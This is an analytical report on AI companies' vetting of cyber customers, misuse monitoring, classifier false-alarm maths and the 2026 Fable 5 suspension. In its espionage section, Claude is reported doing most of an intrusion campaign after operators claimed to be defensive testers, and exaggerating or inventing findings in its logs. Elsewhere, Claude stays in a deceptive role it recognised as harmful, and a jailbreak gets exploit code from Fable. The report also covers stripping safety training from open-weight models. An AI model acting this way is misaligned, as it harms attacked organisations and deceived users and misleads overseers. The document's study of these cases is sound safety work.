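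| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | The customer | No review by Anthropic's staff required |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | On infrastructure the customer controls | The customer, with the type and severity also going to OpenAI | Only if the customer shares them |

Sending the alert to the customer makes sense if a thief steals a login or an employee misuses the model. The customer's own security team wants to stop the misuse and can tell an approved test from a strange one far better than Anthropic can. But if the customer itself is misusing the model, the alert goes to the culprit. Anthropic could still act through its automatic enforcement, but its staff might never look at the case.

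OpenAI's version handles a dishonest customer better, because OpenAI learns that something is wrong and can cut the customer off. Paragon learns less from the audit register in its spyware, though how much less depends partly on whether an OpenAI customer could delete or alter the stored prompts before the software analysed them. OpenAI would not learn whom the customer had attacked, so it might have nothing to tell the victim.

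OpenAI also reserves the right to end zero data retention for a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read prompts that its software flags. But OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing, which would give a dishonest customer time to stop any misuse.

Selling through cloud providers also complicates monitoring. Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon sells other companies' AI models, does not yet support human review of automated safety alerts, which Anthropic requires by default for vetted cyber customers. Anthropic therefore offers the Cyber Verification Program on Bedrock only to organisations it has exempted from data retention. A bank without an exemption cannot join there, even if it is willing to have its prompts stored and reviewed. Anthropic plans to admit customers who use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards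 once that system is available. On one of Google's platforms, the customer has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location.

OpenAI offers Daybreak on Bedrock to customers it has approved. In April, it was more hesitant about other companies' platforms. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI had warned it might limit permissive models where it had less direct visibility into the user, the environment or the purpose.

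### Passing the capability on

Suppose the testing firm has its approval, and a regional bank asks it to look for flaws in the bank's payment software. Approval for the Cyber Verification Program covers only the firm's own systems, so it needs a second approval to serve clients. The answer depends on what the bank would receive:

| What the firm offers the bank | Anthropic's category | Status in early December 2026 |
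|---|---|---|
| The firm's staff use Claude and give the bank a report they have reviewed | Managed service | Open for applications |
| The bank runs a scanner but cannot direct the model or see its raw output | Constrained product | Open for defensive products, with data retention |
| The bank's staff can give the model their own instructions | Unconstrained product | Not yet available |

For the managed service, the firm describes how the work runs, who operates the model and what the bank gets. A named company officer must sign off, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The firm must apply again for every other service it wants to sell. If it serves the bank without approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme. Approval for the scanner became possible only recently, because in October Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products that clients would operate.

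The categories reflect Anthropic's view that direct access to the model is the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can keep trying to steer it. Someone who receives only a patch cannot ask for an exploit instead. Anthropic applies the same principle to businesses on its Enterprise plan, which can use Mythos 5 to scan their own code through Claude Security. This product returns findings and suggested fixes without giving them direct access to the model.

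This is sound but incomplete, because a finished report can also be dangerous. If the "bank" were a front company that did not own the payment software, the report would give it a list of weaknesses in somebody else's system. Anthropic's application covers the service and the firm that runs it, so the firm has to find out whether its client is genuine. American exporters who sell through distributors similarly depend on them to check the buyers.

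OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak customers to resell access or build it into products for outsiders. It makes exceptions for approved partners, which can offer product integrations or managed services. These partners do not pass the model itself to clients, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). By September, partners had announced more than 35 such products and services.

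Anthropic first required members of Project Glasswing to keep their findings confidential, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Dario Amodei that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic said the members had asked for confidentiality in the early stages, and changed the agreements so that they could share findings with other companies, governments, journalists and the public, as long as they disclosed the flaws responsibly. The change was probably right, because although confidentiality helps keep flaws from attackers, only about 50 large organisations had Mythos at the time, and everyone else who ran the same software needed to know what to fix.

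### Losing access

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An individual OpenAI customer can lose access to Daybreak by removing the required security key, and has to verify their identity again to get it back. Neither company has to recover anything from the customer's premises, as the United States would have had to with Guatemala's jeeps. But exploits the model has already written will keep working even after access ends.

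OpenAI found a technical problem in its own verification process, removed Blue access from the affected individuals and apologised. Some of them had to apply again under the current rules. OpenAI didn't say how many people were affected or what had gone wrong. If the problem had let people through without a proper check, they would have had the relaxed safeguards until OpenAI noticed.

### No published figures on misuse

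In April, OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By September, thousands of defenders were using Daybreak across 2,000 "approved organizations and workspaces", according to OpenAI. The number of separate customers is probably lower, because one organisation can have several workspaces. Anthropic does not appear to have published a total for the Cyber Verification Program.

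Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it has refused, how many approvals it has withdrawn for misuse, or how often vetted customers have misused the capabilities it unlocked. The State Department publishes the share of its Blue Lantern checks that have unfavorable results, and even NSO Group used to report how many customers it had suspended or dropped. Without similar figures, outsiders can't tell how often vetted customers misuse these models or how often the companies catch them.

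A count of withdrawals alone would be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean poor vetting or good monitoring. It would help if the companies also said how each case was discovered. If victims or the police reported most cases, the stored prompts would be less useful than Anthropic hopes, and customers would have a stronger case for keeping their prompts private.

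## How AI companies look for misuse in customer traffic

AI companies have published almost nothing about misuse by vetted customers, but they have described many cases among ordinary ones. Since early 2024, OpenAI has published threat reports on misuse that its investigators found and stopped. Anthropic and Google now publish similar reports. The reports give some idea of how a company narrows millions of conversations down to a few accounts to ban, and how long that takes.

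### From one exchange to a ban

The search for misuse can have five steps:

1. Automatic classifiers check each request and answer, and can block an exchange as it happens.
2. Other software summarises many exchanges and groups similar ones, which can reveal a pattern that no single exchange shows.
3. Investigators look for links between accounts, to find out whether one person or organisation is behind them.
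4. Human reviewers read the flagged material and decide whether the customer has broken the rules.
5. The company warns the customer, blocks the requests, demands proof of identity or bans the accounts. In serious cases it may also tell victims, other AI companies or the authorities.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that went through most of these steps. In May 2026 a user asked for help with a grant application to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and escape the immune system. A classifier blocked every exchange about the research. Such research can help with vaccines, but Anthropic investigated further because the work was due to take place at a military research institute.

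The investigators found a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed governments and other AI companies. The classifier had worked, but the ban achieved little. The platform's operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit documents from the same chikungunya research.

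Other misuse contains nothing that a classifier would block. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play most of the people on a network of more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented characters talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the payments. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

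Anthropic also deliberately lets some worrying work through. Its biology classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic effects, so it hardly interfered with two projects that used Claude to redesign toxins. These projects could have produced new medicines or new poisons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such technical work, and that it also needs to know who its customers are and keep records. It eventually banned the accounts in both projects because they connected from unsupported countries, which is much easier to establish than intent.

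### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators got Claude to help by claiming that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. These claims alone would not distinguish them from a genuine penetration-testing firm.

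The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

The human operators chose the targets, and Claude did most of the remaining work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen logins and the final choice of what to take. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

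Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, so it may have missed work that the operators did without Claude.

The attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. Each task looked legitimate on its own, but at its peak the group was sending thousands of requests, with several operations per second, which no human tester could match. Anthropic has not published how long the campaign ran before it was detected.

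Over ten days, Anthropic established the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Ten days is quick compared with the years that the State Department left some weapons cases open. But an attacker using an agent may need only hours. In a case from Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. To interrupt an attack like that, an AI company has to let software block the account before anyone reads the evidence.

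Anthropic, the seller in this case, found the misuse itself, whereas outsiders made the first public discovery in the spyware cases. Some victims may have learned of the break-in from Anthropic. However, the public account of the campaign is Anthropic's own and includes no internet addresses or other technical traces that outside researchers could check. The company did publish such traces for several cases in 2026.

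### What an agent's log leaves out

An agent's log can be wrong. During the espionage campaign, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported having passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. An investigator relying only on the log would have counted successes that never happened, so a company needs to confirm the results with victims or technical evidence.

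The log also records only what passes through the company's model. An agent's tools often run on the customer's computers, and the customer may use models from several companies at once. The dating-app studio used Claude for the conversations, another company's model to suggest short replies for the real people it had hired, and a third model to make pictures. Anthropic passed its findings to the other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that misuse is seldom limited to one platform and that a Chinese influence operator had used more than one AI model.

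People also do part of the work in operations that misuse AI. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for had produced much of what the centre published. OpenAI could ban the operatives' accounts, but doing so would not close the centre.

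A small amount of AI traffic can lead investigators to a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed expert institute in Israel. The institute's website was full of copied academic work and included a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia.

Long agent tasks also make monitoring more expensive, and participants at workshops run by Rao and colleagues singled them out as a strain on resources. The researchers also cite a warning that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of the activity they monitor. If an operator approves four hours of Claude's work in ten minutes, a reviewer still has four hours of activity to examine.

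### Copying Claude

In distillation, a developer trains one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies often do this with their own models. Anthropic objects when a rival does it secretly with Claude, and in September 2026 it said that it had disrupted such campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies since February. It gave the volume of traffic for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
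|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages are simple divisions, and assume that the first two campaigns lasted the full three months.

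These campaigns combined diversion with a purpose violation. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies used fraudulent accounts, and they used the answers to train competing models. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. One person typing would have far fewer, but a legitimate business that has built Claude into its software could easily have that many, so volume alone is weak evidence of copying.

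When Anthropic is confident that requests belong to a copying campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation instead of banning them one at a time, because an organisation can switch to other accounts after a ban. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba case, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

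Anthropic does not say how many of the 151 million exchanges it blocked. But it says Alibaba used the transcripts to help train three versions of its Qwen models, so many must have succeeded, and a ban cannot recover those answers.

The safeguards on Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, seem to have worked better. Zhipu tried to copy the model's cybersecurity skills but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its staff turned to an older Claude model and a rival American company's model because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker, so part of the problem moved to another company.

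Anthropic competes with all of these companies, and outsiders cannot examine the account data behind its accusations. Google (2026), also a competitor of Anthropic, reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to extract the abilities of AI models. This gives some support to Anthropic's general claim that companies copy models in this way, but it does not confirm who was behind the accounts that Anthropic banned.

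### Why most alerts can be false

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI company handles 10 million sessions in a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

The classifier flags 90 of the 100 harmful sessions. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000. The company therefore has about 10,090 alerts, and only 90 of them, or 0.9%, are true. More generally, if a share *p* of sessions is harmful, and the classifier flags a share *s* of the harmful ones and *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alerts that are true is:

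*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

At ten minutes each, one day's alerts would take about 1,700 hours to review, or about 210 people working eight-hour shifts. The table shows what would help.

| Assumption | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Classifier flags every harmful session | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| A tenth as many false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
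| Ten times as many harmful sessions | 900 | 10,000 | 8.3% |
| A second automatic check on every alert | 81 | 100 | 45% |

The reviewers' workload depends far more on the number of false alarms than on the share of harmful sessions caught. The last row shows the result if the second check keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. Reviewers then get 181 alerts instead of 10,090, but the company misses 19 harmful sessions instead of 10.

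Looking at whole accounts can work even better. Suppose the 100 harmful sessions come from five accounts with 20 sessions each, and the harmless ones come from a million accounts with ten each. The company reviews only accounts with at least three alerts. If false alarms occur at random, the chance that a harmless account has three or more is about one in 8 million, so on most days reviewers would see no harmless accounts. They would almost certainly see all five harmful ones.

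In practice, some customers are much more likely than others to cause false alarms. A penetration tester could trigger the classifier every working day and appear on the reviewers' list as reliably as a criminal, which is one reason to vet such customers in advance. The method also depends on investigators knowing which accounts belong to the same operation, since a campaign like Alibaba's involves thousands of accounts.

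Reviewers may find it hard to recognise the most dangerous customers, whom they would want to check first. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared a year of Anthropic's cases with a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The patterns it found cast doubt on using an attacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques used, as a sign of risk. According to Anthropic's September report, lone operators with AI can now run campaigns that until recently would have required a skilled team.

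### The cases nobody detected

The latest threat reports describe increasingly automated attacks. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI at every stage and targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from basic prompts to teams of autonomous agents. OpenAI's recent reports have dealt more with propaganda. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covered two groups of accounts, one of which blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. In October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered the Russian research centre and an Iranian network of invented journalists.

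These reports cannot show how much misuse the companies miss. A company that detects 90 harmful sessions may have caught 90% of 100 or 10% of 900, and its threat report would look the same either way. The published cases are also not a representative sample of detected misuse, since Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases.

The same uncertainty applies when a company finds no misuse. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and pointed to their safeguards as the reason. Zhipu's failure with Fable supports that explanation. But Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted up to August, and Fable had been on sale only since June, with an interruption. Careful attackers may also escape detection.

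A company could estimate its miss rate by reading a random sample of sessions, but misuse may be too rare for that to work well. In the example above, a random sample of 10,000 sessions would have only about a one in ten chance of including a harmful one. If reviewers found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3,000 of the day's 10 million sessions were harmful, a limit 30 times the true number. The reviewers would also have to recognise harmful sessions, and according to the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed, correct labels for live traffic are often late, expensive or unavailable.

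A company can more cheaply run planted tests, in which it pays testers to imitate attackers and counts how many of the simulated attacks its monitors catch. These tests only measure how well the monitors catch attacks the testers have thought of.

An AI company can probably best check how much misuse its monitors miss by comparing their results with outside evidence. Suppose security firms investigating break-ins found 20 attackers who had used the company's AI model, and its monitors had already flagged 12 of them. The company would have some reason to think it misses about 40% of such attackers. The true figure could be higher, because attackers who are careless enough for a security firm to catch may also be easier for the AI company to notice.

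Google is well placed to make this comparison. It says its May report combined information from Gemini, its AI model, with break-in investigations by Mandiant, its security firm. Google has also reported finding an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and believes someone used AI to develop it. A company without an incident-response business would need victims and security firms to share such finds.

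### Gaps in practice and in law

Rao and colleagues found that companies lack trusted guidelines on what to monitor and how to respond to anything unusual. They list tracking terms-of-service violations as a gap, because workshop participants said that many organisations do not look for them. They also cite a study by Kevin Klyman, one of their co-authors, that found little public information on how developers respond to violations or whether customers can appeal. Appeals matter because a classifier that blocks thousands of innocent sessions a day will lead to some mistaken bans.

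Companies also have trouble sharing information with each other. A business that offers a developer's model to its own customers may hold logs with personal data that it cannot legally share without consent, and its privacy promises to large customers can also prevent sharing. No central body collects reports of serious flaws. Several public databases record AI incidents, but they use different criteria, and workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

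Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to track, document and report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It does not require companies to read their customers' prompts or to store them for a set period.

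The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more detailed. Signatories promise to monitor their models after release. The code suggests methods such as privacy-preserving logging and analysis of prompts and answers, channels for reporting problems, and gathering information about breaches of a model's usage rules. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm.

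The deadline starts only once the company knows its model was involved, so a company that monitors badly may miss incidents and have less to report than one that monitors well. The general duty to monitor is meant to prevent this, but regulators would need some evidence of a company's miss rate to tell whether it was meeting that duty.

### Reading other people's conversations

People tell AI models things they would not want a stranger to read. Rao and colleagues cite therapy apps as one example. In the base-rate calculation, reviewers who opened every alert would read 10,000 innocent sessions a day to find 90 harmful ones. Removing names does not fully protect users' privacy, because the times and details of their activity may be enough to identify them.

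Misuse investigations can also expose the data of people who aren't the AI company's customers. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. One customer, whom Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance-camera data about a single person. Another had revealed working passwords from several large Chinese companies. Neither customer had chosen to send anything to Anthropic. Moonshot was responsible for that, but Anthropic's investigators still learned a great deal about people who had never agreed to Anthropic's terms.

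Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company argues that AI providers can see threats that governments cannot, and that sharing early findings helps governments prepare. That is plausible for dangerous virus research. But searching by institution and sharing the findings also means that scientists doing harmless work may be investigated because of their employer, and that a commercial service can become a source of foreign intelligence.

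Privacy-preserving analysis tries to find patterns without exposing individuals. Anthropic described its tool for this, Clio, in 2024. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, Claude writes a description of each group, and the system discards any group so small that it might identify someone. Analysts can study how customers use Claude by reading these descriptions instead of the conversations. In an early use, Clio revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules.

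Clio's developers acknowledge that it cannot establish for certain what a user intends. Rao and colleagues also quote them on a trade-off between privacy and detail. A minimum group size protects a lone dissident but also hides a lone attacker. After Clio finds a suspicious group, somebody still has to look at particular accounts before the company can fairly ban anyone.

Clio therefore cannot replace human review, but it can reduce how much reviewers read. If software looks for patterns first, reviewers can open a few suspicious accounts instead of thousands of individual alerts, which is better for privacy and accuracy. This works for spam, copying and long hacking campaigns, where the misuse leaves a pattern, but not for a customer who needs only one dangerous answer. To catch those requests, the company still has to check each exchange and accept some false alarms.

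## Capabilities that users unlock without permission

AI companies unlock hacking skills for customers they have vetted, but other users try to reach the same skills without asking. The possible responses depend largely on who holds the model's weights. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 within hours because of a reported way around its safeguards. Nobody could withdraw an open-weight model this way, because its users have their own copies.

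### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another matter. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Fortune (2026) reported. Jassy told Bessent about Fable but stressed that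 he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to The Decoder.

The administration and Anthropic describe Friday 12 June differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Both accounts could be true. Digital Today reported that the administration had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still refused, the government used export controls.

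The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. By 10 p.m. the company had shut Fable down.

### A ban on foreigners

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in the letter to get a licence before exporting two of its AI models to any destination or giving any "foreign person" access to them, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

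Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion. His concern was end use, but the order restricted access by nationality. Neither the government nor Anthropic could readily identify the few users who worked for a hostile intelligence service. The ban therefore also covered a British programmer, and Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

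Some early customers kept access to Mythos Preview, the older model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release widely. The industrial security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco confirmed that they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been about to join the same programme but learned that it would not get access.

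Lutnick named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in his letter, which may explain why Preview stayed available. It does not explain why ENISA was excluded, and Anthropic did not say how it chose who kept access. The Next Web objected that the order left a private company to decide which security teams kept a powerful tool. Still, keeping Preview running for a small group of vetted firms was less risky than it sounds, because Anthropic knew who they were.

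### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic objected that the flaw was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. When it later tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of exploit code.

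Anthropic sets Fable's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless so that they are less likely to miss a dangerous one. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests within this margin, while a more serious one gets the model to do something harmful. Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as minor and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

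The government took the jailbreak much more seriously. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official also said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. This argument depends less on how serious the flaw was, because any delay would give defenders more time.

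*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer's analysis from Centre Law Group, found the government's case persuasive because officials could stop the possible export first and settle the technical dispute later. That reasoning is strongest in the first hours, when nobody knows how far a technique reaches. It is weaker here because the government left on sale other models that could do the same things. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

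The flaw looks minor on the public evidence, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The company's comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, and a more determined attacker might have got further with the same technique.

Anthropic keeps Fable's traffic for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, so it could have helped settle this by searching the three days of use for other people trying the technique. It did not report such a search in either of its public statements, and said only that nobody had disclosed to it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

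### Is a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Under export law's "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country.

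But it is unclear what Anthropic exports when somebody in another country asks Fable a question. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control:

| Possible export | What the foreign user receives | Difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Nothing, since they stay on Anthropic's servers | A control would reach Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary users |
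| Dangerous answers | The answer itself | The order covered the whole model, including harmless answers |
| Any use of the model | The ability to send requests | Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical of the legal basis than Rozenshtein, who thought it plausible. The Commerce Department said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not by itself mean that anyone has released it. According to the essay, the government will probably reply that a foreign company can copy a model by distillation. The essay counters that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet supplying that program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

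Distillation helps the government's case more than this comparison suggests, because Anthropic says Alibaba used millions of Claude's answers to train its own models. But it is a much stronger reason to limit mass copying than to ban one person from asking one question. The letter is also inconsistent, because one of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from specific countries, while the order applied to foreigners from every country.

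No court decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The House voted for the Remote Access Security Act in January, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered remote use of a model.

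### The terms of return

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore it to "certain trusted partners" while Fable stayed blocked. The approved group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic shut it down.

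As part of the settlement, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Even a 1% failure rate would matter if users could make unlimited attempts, since 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. However, Anthropic says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The new classifier also blocks more of lawful users' harmless requests during routine programming.

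The settlement included monitoring as well, in general terms. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three things that Anthropic agreed to do:

- detect and deal with security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. The government therefore has a way to punish a breach, which Anthropic lacked in its dealings with the Pentagon. But the reported terms don't define malicious activity or set a deadline for Anthropic to report it.

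Anthropic made further promises in public. It would give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and set up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a technique on four points:

1. how much ability it adds beyond tools that people can already get;
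2. how many kinds of attack it works for;
3. how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack;
4. how easily others could find or obtain it.

Amazon's technique would score very low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are right. A scale like this might have helped both sides in June, when they were arguing about seriousness without a shared measure. The companies writing the scale also sell or host the models that officials would judge by it, so the government would need its own testers to check the scores. It had such testers in June, when researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

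### Recalling a hosted model

The June order shows how quickly a seller can recall a capability that runs on its own computers. Anthropic shut Fable down less than five hours after the letter. R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Fable had one because every request had to reach computers that Anthropic controlled or its cloud partners ran. The recall could not retrieve the answers Fable had already given in its three days on sale.

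The suspension also affected many people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic said it was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Businesses that had built Fable into their software faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to look for tools that automatically switch to the newest model, because a business could be using Fable without having chosen it.

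Anthropic could have made the recall narrower if it had known more about its customers. The partial return on 26 June worked this way, because officials could approve named organisations. Doing the same for the general public would mean checking the identity and nationality of everyone who uses a chatbot, which is a heavy burden to place on all users in order to be able to cut off access for a few.

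Limiting the recall to one capability looks more promising. Fable already passed suspicious cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and a stricter classifier eventually ended the dispute. While training that classifier, Anthropic might have sent all security and programming work to Opus 4.8 and left the rest of Fable running. Programmers would still have lost a lot, but translators would have noticed no difference.

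The government's approach also worried people who accept that it needs such a power. Amodei had argued that month that the government should be able to block models that outside testing finds too dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The administration had instead used a private letter against one company it was already fighting in court. It soon pressed a competitor, OpenAI, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI.

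### Removing the safeguards from open weights

Kimi K2.7, which matched Fable in Anthropic's tests, belongs to a family of models whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot has released. Lutnick could not have recalled it with a letter. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, told Reuters it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

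Users of open-weight models can train the refusals out of them without needing a jailbreak. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2, and the model kept its general abilities. The same year, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that people can also weaken safety training by accident. Models trained further on ordinary, harmless examples became more willing to answer harmful requests.

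These experiments used models that are now old, but the basic problem has not changed. The trained refusals are part of the weights, which the user can alter. Separate filters are even easier to remove, since the user can run the model without them. An AI company that lets customers train a model on its own service can at least inspect their training examples and test the resulting model before anybody uses it.

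### Meta's licence and the Chinese military

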